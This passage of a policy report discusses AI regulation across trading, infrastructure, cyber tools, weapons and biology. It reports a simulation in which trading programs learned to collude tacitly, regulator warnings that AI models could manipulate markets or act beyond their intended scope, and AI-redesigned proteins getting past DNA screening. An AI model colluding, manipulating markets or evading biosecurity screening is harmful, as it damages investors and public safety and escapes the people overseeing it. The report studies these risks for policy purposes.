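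Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, the US price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, which made it hard to value funds that held paused stocks. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had closed the market early on two days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a theoretical study by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, offers an explanation. Investors who fear that a halt will trap them may sell before it comes, which makes the halt more likely.

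### Registration, source code and principles

In 2015 the CFTC proposed a more intrusive system for futures. It would have required some automated trading firms to register even if they held no customers' money, and to hand over their source code without a subpoena. It would also have required firms, brokers and exchanges to use a detailed list of risk controls. Trading firms and exchanges objected strongly, and the commission voted three to two to drop the plan (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020).

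The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the list would have locked in 2015 controls as technology changed, and that exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator. Three principles replaced the plan, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 8331-20*. They require exchanges to have rules that prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to report significant disruptions promptly.

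The final vote was four to one, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who had opposed the withdrawal, supported the principles as an "incremental step" (*Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, 2020).

Dropping source-code inspection was probably a small loss. An inspector who read Knight's new software could easily have missed the problem, which was that one server didn't have it. Registration would have been more useful, because a regulator needs to know who runs a program before it can ask how they control it. The EU shows that a regulator can have registration without source-code inspection. Firms there must tell their regulator that they use trading algorithms, and the regulator can ask for a description of their strategies and limits.

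Leaving the details to exchanges also creates a conflict of interest, because exchanges earn fees from the fast traders they are supposed to restrain. Tarbert accepted that principles would be "toothless" if the CFTC didn't monitor and enforce them.

### Programs that learn to trade

Most of these controls screen for orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced. A program that learns from experience could do harm with orders that look normal. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs earned more than they should have in a competitive market, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

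The programs came to collude in two ways. In calmer markets, each program learned not to trade aggressively, because doing so led the others to do the same and cut everyone's profits. In noisier markets, the programs abandoned aggressive strategies after unlucky results, even though those strategies would have been profitable in the long run. Collusion may be much harder in real markets, which have many competitors using different software. But price collars wouldn't catch it, and cartel law usually requires an agreement, and these programs made none.

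The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that the models could collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, raises concerns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* about AI agents that act without human approval or beyond their intended scope, and about badly designed rewards that lead agents to harm investors or markets.

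RTS 6 requires firms to monitor for manipulation, but its rules on updates fit learning programs poorly. A firm must record who made and who approved each material change to its software. If a program changes its own strategy overnight, there may be nobody to record, and it is unclear how much the program can change before the firm has to test it again. A firm could avoid these problems by freezing the program after training and treating each retrained version as a new program.

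### Grids, cyber tools and weapons

The approach used in trading depends on people being able to stop an action and tolerate the mistakes they fail to stop. Even in trading, they can't always undo a mistake. Exchanges cancelled Knight Capital's trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved most, and Knight had to bear the rest of the loss.

| System | Can people undo a mistake? | Is the harm mostly financial? | Does every action pass a point where someone can block it? |
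|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, at the broker and the exchange |
| Grid controller | Often, if they act before equipment fails | No, a long blackout can kill | Yes, if the grid company routes every command through its own checks |
| Cyber tool | Rarely, once data is stolen or destroyed | Often, but an attack on a hospital can kill | Only if its operator or host sets up such a point |
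| Weapon that picks its own targets | No, once someone is dead | No | Before launch; afterwards only while a link works |

Of the systems in this report, grid controllers are the most like trading algorithms. A grid company could check every command from an AI controller against limits that the AI's supplier can't change, much as a broker must control its own limits. It could also restrict how far the controller may change the voltage within an hour. But a grid can't pause as the market did for five seconds, so conventional automation has to take over when the controller reaches a limit. The flash crash is also a reason to give the regional coordinator limits of its own, since controllers in neighbouring regions can interact badly, as trading algorithms did.

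This kind of supervision works for cyber tools only if someone creates the equivalent of an exchange. A security company testing a client's network could send all of its program's traffic through a gateway that allows connections only to that client's computers and cuts the program off after a set number of attempts. This would prevent many accidents, but it wouldn't stop criminals, who have no reason to use the gateway. A developer that runs a hacking model on its own servers can also block requests from criminals, but it can no longer do so once people can download the model.

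Of the four areas, weapons fit the trading model worst. The limits the Red Cross recommends on area, duration and number of attacks would cap the damage, much as a working limit would have capped Knight's loss. But a trading firm can set its limit at an amount of money it can afford to lose, whereas a weapon limited to ten attacks could still attack civilians ten times.

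## Should restrictions depend on what a system is for or on what it can do?

In biology, restrictions should depend mainly on what a system can do, because its developer's good intentions don't limit what other people can design with it. For power grids and weapons, what the system is for matters more. Both tests can give the wrong result. Training computation, the usual proxy for capability, is a poor guide to which biological tools are dangerous.

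A rule with an intended-purpose trigger applies to a system because of the use its provider declares, such as sorting job applications. A rule with a capability trigger applies because of what the system can do, or because of a proxy such as the computation used to train it. Aguirre's suggested higher tier for expert virology systems has a capability trigger, since it would apply even to a developer who only wanted to cure a disease.

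Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or generate molecules, proteins or genomes. Researchers use them to look for medicines, vaccines and better enzymes. Smith, Rose and colleagues call these tools "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). Most are also passive, so the two-property permission easily covers them, even though a few might help someone design a pathogen.

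### How each trigger can fail

Suppose a university team trains a small model to predict how an influenza virus might change to escape current vaccines. The team wants to update vaccines sooner and declares that as the model's purpose. Someone who wanted a virus that vaccines can't stop would be interested in the same predictions. The declared purpose is honest, but it gives a regulator no reason to look at the model.

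Some developers might lie about a system's purpose, or describe it vaguely as, for example, "research software". Purposes also change after release. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the example of AlphaFold 2. Its developers built it to predict protein structures, and researchers later adapted it to predict which changes to human proteins stop them working. That adaptation was harmless, but the developer of a downloadable model might never hear about a harmful one.

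A capability trigger avoids these problems but requires measuring what a system can do. Testers can mark a chatbot's answers to virology questions, but the only conclusive test of whether a design tool can produce a more dangerous virus would be to make the virus, which nobody should do. Testers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the tool predicts existing laboratory results. What the tool can achieve also depends on its user, as with the skilled team that used Evo to make viable viruses that infect bacteria.

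Capability triggers also restrict legitimate research, because vaccine designers need the same ability that an attacker would. Inaccurate tests would add to the burden. If 20 of 1,000 biological tools were dangerous, a test that caught 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others would flag 18 dangerous tools and 98 harmless ones.

Sorting tools by function first would reduce false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on tools that contribute to biological design and engineering, and mostly sets aside those for benign classification or quality control. If this step removed 800 harmless tools from the example, false alarms would fall from 98 to 18.

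### Both triggers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose and general-purpose models according to their capability. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include designing proteins or viruses, though stricter duties also apply to AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

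The act partly accounts for changes of purpose. A company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. This rule works on businesses that want to sell their products legally, but it would not deter a terrorist.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they say the model is for.

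A specialised biological model can fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) write in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity, that the act has no separate category for such models and that a stand-alone research model may not count as high-risk. They think some might count as general-purpose if regulators accept several tasks within biology as general enough. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines make this less likely. They suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, so a model that generates only DNA sequences would not qualify.

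The act lets the Commission consider whether a model's inputs or outputs include biological sequences when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. The act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, so the influenza model would probably face no duties under it.

The Commission proposed a partial remedy in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, an advisory group would monitor biological AI models throughout their lifecycle. If the group suspected a "biological systemic risk", it could alert EU institutions and refer the model to the bodies that run the AI Act. This would cover small models, but the group could not restrict them itself.

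### Evidence about biological tools

In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their drug-discovery model could also be used to design toxic compounds. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so the result doesn't show that the new compounds would work or that an amateur could produce them. But the company was honest and the model's purpose was benign, so a rule that restricted systems based on their intended purpose would have missed the danger.

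For their 2025 Global Risk Index, the research institute RAND Europe and CLTR found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case (RAND, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*). Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

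More than 60 per cent of the tools rated Red are open source, so their developers can't recall them. But Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper testing, so a Red rating doesn't prove that a tool can help make a weapon. About half of the 57 tools needed no immediate action, which is a reason not to treat the whole field as dangerous.

Few developers add safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* examined 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards in 3.2 per cent. An earlier survey of 375 tools had found them in 3 per cent. The difference between chatbots and specialised tools is very large:

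| Measure | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Leading language models with documented safeguards | 95% |
| All other biological models with documented safeguards | 1.4% |
| All models with a documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| All models whose trained weights anyone can download | About 23% |

Many of these tools could do little harm and don't need safeguards, so the low share of tools with safeguards is less alarming than it looks. Epoch AI relied mostly on AI to extract the information from papers, though people checked every reported safeguard. Epoch AI didn't test whether the safeguards work.

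Developers can train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a model that only processes DNA has no information about what its user intends and can't refuse. The review concludes that most of the safety has to come from controls outside the model, such as checks on who may use it.

### The 10²³ FLOP threshold of 2023

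For about 15 months, the United States had a capability trigger for specialised biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on their security and safety testing if a model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The order didn't ban these models or require a licence.

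The table compares four models with that threshold and with the treaty limits proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Each row covers the largest version of a model. The developers of ESM3 published its figure. The figure for Evo 2 is an estimate based on its 40 billion parameters and the 9.3 trillion units of DNA it was trained on, using the standard six operations per parameter per unit.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | 2023 US threshold | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
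|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (2022) | About 10²² | Below | Close to the limit for unmonitored training |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 6 × 10²³ | 6 times above | Allowed with approval |
| ESM3 (2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 times above | Illegal without an exemption |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times above | Illegal without an exemption |

All four are far below Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. The order would have covered the larger models, but not necessarily the most dangerous tools. Evo 2's developers assessed its risks before release and left certain viruses out of its training data. A much smaller model trained on exactly those viruses could be more useful to an attacker, and the order would not have required anyone to report it. The downloadable version of ESM3, which has one-seventieth as many parameters as the largest version, also took far less computation to train than the threshold.

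Computation is a better proxy for what chatbots can do, because their abilities grow fairly predictably with it. Whether it also works for biological tools is an open question, according to *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* by GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than computation does. About a fifth of the models in its survey are adaptations of existing ones, and adapting a model usually takes much less computation than building it.

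The word "mainly" also created a loophole. Epoch AI calculated that a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could have all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences in its training data, and that data would still be mostly text. Neither threshold would have required the model to be reported, even if it was better at biology than a small specialised model that did have to be reported. The only model Epoch AI identified above the biological threshold at the time, xTrimoPGLM-100B, came from China, where an American order had little influence.

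The threshold ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before the release of Evo 2. No federal threshold for biological models has replaced it.

California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require the largest developers to plan for catastrophic harm, including harm from biological weapons. Both laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, with no lower threshold for biology, so Evo 2 would need about 45 times as much computation to reach it.

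In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and use it to decide which models to treat as "covered frontier models" (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026)). The test measures a capability directly instead of counting computation, but it doesn't cover biology, where the federal government has focused mostly on controlling purchases of synthetic DNA.

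### Dangerous data and tests before release

Training data may be a better basis for a biological trigger than computation. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that when developers left viral data out of ESM3 and Evo 2, the models performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the same researchers later gave Evo 2 the kind of data that had been left out, and its predictions about human viruses improved. The data therefore affect what a model can do, but leaving them out of a downloadable model provides little protection if others can get them elsewhere.

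Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the most dangerous data before developers can train on them. They propose five levels of control, the lowest of which covers the vast majority of biological data and imposes no restrictions. The highest is for data that link changes in a potential pandemic virus to greater transmissibility, virulence or ability to evade immunity. Approved researchers could work with the most sensitive data inside a secure computing facility, which would keep the data and the trained model from leaving. Governments would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak.

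The Future of Life Institute's Senate roadmap would also restrict dangerous data, but these levels specify which data a regulator should look for. They would apply only to newly created data, since nobody can recall what is already public. They are also based on the assumption that an AI model needs laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves to learn the virus's most dangerous properties. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models can already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses thrive. If this approach keeps improving, the levels would need revision.

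Tests before release could catch dangerous models that rules on training data miss. In their priorities for openly released models, Bengio and colleagues call for testing what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. For biological tools, testing the retrained model matters more than testing the original, because a user can add the data that a careful developer removed. Bengio and colleagues also want studies of how much a model increases a would-be attacker's abilities, with a practical threshold for unacceptable risk.

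University teams build most of the publicly documented biological models, but they can't easily pay for such studies. Testing only tools that design or predict changes in pathogens would keep the cost down. Developers would need to test a model before publishing it, because a bad result afterwards would come too late.

### Control at DNA synthesis

To turn a virus design into a real virus, a person usually has to get DNA or RNA made, either by ordering it from a company or by printing it on a benchtop machine. Companies can screen orders by comparing each sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether a chatbot, a specialised tool or a person designed the sequence.

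A 2024 American framework required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that stated publicly that they screened orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements:

- Federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
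- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
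- Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its largest gap is that it doesn't cover people without federal money, so a criminal could look for a supplier that serves only private customers and doesn't screen. NIST's work also depends on funding it may not get.

Biosecurity experts mostly welcome the policy but see other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* report. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that no single supplier sees everything a customer buys. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that older benchtop machines are still in use, and that researchers can modify organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch.

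AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins got past some screening tools. After updates by their makers, the tools caught on average 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

A follow-up by Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated tools on short fragments of such sequences. Two of them reliably detected fragments of only 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. The new American requirement therefore looks achievable. But Horvitz still sees an urgent need for other kinds of screening, because AI design tools keep improving. One idea is to watermark AI-designed proteins so that a supplier can recognise them, as Google DeepMind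 has done in a proof of concept (NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*). This could speed up legitimate orders, but attackers would probably use a tool that adds no watermark.

Congress could close the funding gap with a law covering every supplier, and both chambers have bills that would do so. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies have an interest in putting this duty on DNA suppliers, but leaders of American DNA companies, whose firms would do the screening, signed too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that a national law might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt American rules to keep access to the American market.

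### The argument for acting at the point of use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool people can keep under control, as they have with electricity and the internet. They think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. For biological risks from AI, they would place those defences at the point where someone tries to buy or make the materials for a weapon.

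Their main reason is that harm depends on context. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so they would rely on email filters and secure browsers to stop the theft. Similarly, a request for a protein that enters human cells looks the same whether the protein will deliver a medicine or a toxin. Restricting the model would either block useful work or fail to stop the attacker.

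Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose policies that limit who can have powerful AI. Training is getting cheaper and the knowledge is widespread, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. If only a few companies could build models, a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it. Defenders might also lose access to AI that helps them detect dangerous sequences. They add that defences against ordinary bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will work against AI-assisted bioterrorism too.

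This is a strong argument for better DNA screening, which would be worth having even if AI stopped improving. It is a weaker argument for relying on screening alone, because the 2025 study found that AI designs could get past it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that updates to the screening mostly fixed the problem, as they would expect from a technology that also helps defenders. But the updates came because researchers found the weakness before any known attacker did.

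GovAI also points out that AI tools may pose different biological risks, which call for different safeguards. A chatbot might help an unskilled person repeat something experts already know how to do, and existing controls on materials are a reasonable response to that. Some biological tools might help an expert design something deadlier than any known pathogen, and a list of known dangerous sequences is less useful against a design that resembles none of them.

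A missed order could also start an epidemic, which improving the software afterwards would not undo. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become better at absorbing such shocks, and Gronvall calls for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those investments would also help against natural epidemics, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

Their objections to limiting access apply much less to the narrowest controls. Keeping a small set of pathogen data in secure facilities wouldn't stop companies from competing to build chatbots or ordinary drug-discovery tools. It would slow some defensive research, but approved researchers could still do it.

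Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against labelling a whole domain "high-risk", because risk may vary more between tasks within a domain than between domains. Biology, for example, includes both a model that identifies diseased tomato leaves and one that predicts how a pandemic virus could evade immunity. This is a reason to define the restricted capability precisely, but not to drop the restriction.

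### The right trigger for each domain

For biology, a legislator could withdraw the two-property permission from any tool that designs pathogens or predicts changes that would make them more dangerous, whatever its declared purpose or size. The rule could automatically cover any tool trained on the most restricted pathogen data, and tests could identify others. Mandatory DNA screening would be a second defence against misuse of tools that the rule misses or that are already online. The declared purpose would matter mainly in deciding which researchers get access.

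Capability is also the better trigger for restricting cyber tools, because a defender and an attacker may run the same program to find the same flaw. Capability is easier to measure in cyber than in biology, since testers can build a practice network and see whether the program breaks in. The American test of 2026 does this only to identify frontier models. To cover narrow systems, legislators would have to extend it to purpose-built hacking programs.

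For weapons, restrictions should depend first on what a system is used for. A vision model that finds fawns in a field can also find soldiers, and restricting every model that recognises a warm body would affect thousands of harmless products. Once someone connects such a model to a weapon, the rule should depend on what the whole weapon can do. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the rule by calling a drone "pilot-assisted" even if it can search for and attack people on its own. The Geneva definition is already based on a weapon's abilities, regardless of its designers' intentions.

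It makes sense for restrictions on infrastructure systems to depend on use too, because a voltage controller can't cause a blackout until someone connects it to a grid. A utility would struggle to hide the connection from its regulator, so false declarations are less of a problem than with downloadable software. But the rule should depend on what the controller does on the grid, not on whether its manufacturer calls it a safety component. The duties could then increase with the amount of power the controller can cut off, so that one for a single factory would face fewer checks than one for a whole region.

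## Should defenders be exempt from restrictions on cyber and biological AI?

A ban on AI that can hack or design pathogens needs an exemption for defenders, because otherwise it would restrict the people who fix software and develop vaccines but not criminals, who would ignore it. Attackers will try to claim any such exemption. AI companies created several exemptions for cybersecurity during 2026, and the results suggest that checking users is easier than repairing the flaws they find. Repairs are much slower, and finding flaws does little to protect anyone until they are repaired.

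### The same search for attack and defence

To repair a flaw in a program, an engineer first has to find it, and usually has to prove it is real by making the program fail. An attacker starts the same way, but then turns the failure into a way to break in instead of writing a patch. Defenders often build the attack too, because a working attack helps them decide which flaws to repair first. Companies have long hired penetration testers, who break into a client's network with permission. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders now need AI agents that can do this.

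Vaccine research has the same problem, because researchers may have to grow a dangerous virus to test a vaccine against it.

Far more people need the cyber exemption than the biological one. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a hacking model, 1 per cent of them mean harm, and the checks stop 90 per cent of those. Ten attackers get in. That may be tolerable for hacking, since many capable attackers already exist and the provider can watch what the ten do. With pandemic pathogens, even one attacker could be too many. If only 200 researchers needed a pathogen-design model, the same rates would still give an uncomfortable one-in-five chance, roughly, of letting an attacker in. A biological exemption therefore needs both fewer users and better checks.

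### Anthropic's two versions of one model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, gave them time to find and fix flaws before similar models reached criminals. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations. It initially thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, but it released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

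The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone with a suitable paid account can use Fable. If its safeguards flag a question about hacking or biology, a less capable model usually answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Vetted users can apply for Mythos, which blocks less.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

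- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and organisations with their business registration. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access adds building attacks and authorised break-ins. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. They must show evidence such as professional certificates or published research, and declare that they carry out background checks.
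- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, flight software and bank transfer networks, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It normally stores users' data to check for misuse, though some customers who were already exempt from storage can keep their exemption. The approval loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester can't use it to get help with a biological virus.

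Some of these checks rely on the applicant's word. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but a dishonest team could falsely confirm this. Anthropic alone also decides whom to remove. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the checks to those that banks make on their customers. Banks have a legal duty to identify customers, and "willful blindness" to a customer's crimes is no defence. Anthropic's scheme is mostly its own policy, which it could loosen to win business.

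In June 2026, the lack of identity checks shut out defenders as well. The US government blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign users days after their release. According to Techzine, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no immediate way to tell who was foreign. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, with the government's approval. Hospitals in other countries have the same need to fix their software, so an exemption that depends on one government can leave most of the world's defenders without access at short notice.

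### OpenAI's levels of refusal

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar change in April, when it began to focus less on what its models would do and more on who was asking. Defenders had complained that models often refused legitimate work. By August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two levels. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen cyber requests, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for hacking.

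Removing the filters makes less difference than one might expect. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced attack requests, such as bypassing a login, that each version completed:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier hacking model | 57.3% |
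| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The general model still refused almost everything because it was trained to. Ordering a developer to switch off its filters would therefore do little for penetration testers, who need a differently trained model. Such a model is also more dangerous if someone steals it, because it refuses few requests.

OpenAI checks identities and account security, monitors use, and requires applicants to attest that their work is legitimate. Since September, individual users have had to log in with a hardware security key. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview*, which describes the programme before the August changes, users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access.

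OpenAI treats its strongest general model similarly. It delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in tests (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that ordinary users later got Astra without its full cyber abilities. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, and offered it first to a few approved Red customers. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that Google gives vetted defenders a frontier model with no cyber guardrails.

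### Managed access in biology

Anthropic has a separate programme for life scientists, in which it vets organisations, then gives them access to Mythos or adjusts the biology safeguards on other models. By default, it keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days to check for misuse. The programme covers a general model that can explain laboratory work, and Anthropic can see every request.

Specialised biological tools are harder to manage because researchers often run them on their own computers. Google DeepMind gives academics the trained weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, if they apply and agree to non-commercial use. The non-commercial condition probably has more to do with its drug-discovery business than with biosecurity. Once researchers have the weights, Google DeepMind can't see what the model is doing or stop a copy from reaching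 someone else. The developer of the protein model ESM3 kept the largest version on its own servers and gave users access online.

| Scheme | Who is checked | What they receive | What the provider can monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | People or organisations, by identity and security work | The hosted model with fewer blocks | Requests and answers, with some exceptions |
| OpenAI, cyber | People or organisations, by identity and planned use | A hosted general model or hacking model | Requests and answers |
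| Anthropic, biology | Life-science organisations | The hosted model with adjusted biology safeguards | Requests and answers, with some exceptions |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Academics who apply | A copy of the model | Nothing after the download |

The hosted arrangement is much safer for a narrow tool that could help design a pandemic virus. A university that can't afford to run such a service could place the tool in the kind of secure computing facility that Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data.

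### Narrow tools built on general models

The cyber programmes all involve general-purpose models, so they are only indirect evidence about narrow tools. They show that a company can vet users quickly if it controls the computers the model runs on, but not that anyone can manage a small program that runs on a laptop.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, gives a closer comparison. Seven teams built systems solely to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws for the final. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

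The contest rewarded teams more for repairing flaws than for finding them, so they had a reason to build systems that defenders could use. But a system normally had to prove each flaw with an input that made the program fail. Such an input would save an attacker some work, although turning it into a finished attack would take much more.

These systems each had a narrow task, but most of their reasoning came from commercial language models. They probably wouldn't qualify as narrow AI under Aguirre's definition, which depends on how developers trained a system. The teams also published their code, so a criminal can download a system and connect it to a newer model. If the criminal has downloaded that model too, the model provider's checks don't apply.

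Anthropic has since tried to make a general model behave like a narrow tool. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. A person must approve each patch. This gives a small company most of what it needs without approving it to use the model for hacking.

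It also has a weakness, because a skilled reader can work out from a patch where the flaw is. That matters little if the code is the customer's own private software. But an attacker could upload a copy of an open-source program that thousands of companies use, and learn about flaws that affect all of them. The provider should therefore send findings about shared code to the people who maintain it, and check that a customer owns private code before scanning it.

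### Found faster than fixed

The models are good at finding flaws. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks. According to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, 14 of them were serious, almost a fifth as many as all the serious Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. By November, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox. They had also built working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. These attacks would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it.

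Repairs are falling behind reports of flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 97, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. By 2 November, the totals on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) were 5,087 and 629. The share patched had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

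Human review causes much of the delay. Anthropic's models had flagged about 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and found that about 94 per cent were real. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, so the backlog includes some false alarms. The security company VulnCheck calculated that fewer than a tenth of all findings had reached a maintainer five months into Glasswing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust data it wouldn't release.

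OpenAI's repair project has a better ratio of fixes to findings than Anthropic's. *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches. Maintainers accepted 458 of the patches, equal to about 24 per cent of the issues. OpenAI works on far fewer projects than Anthropic's 680, and the two companies may count findings differently, so the ratios aren't directly comparable. But OpenAI's experts test a patch before asking a busy volunteer to review it, and that probably helps.

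The delay matters because the defenders' head start is short. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a narrower range for hacking. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 3.2 flaws a day from those Anthropic had reported. At that rate, even if nobody reported another flaw, they would fix only about one in seven of those still open, or roughly 640, in six and a half months.

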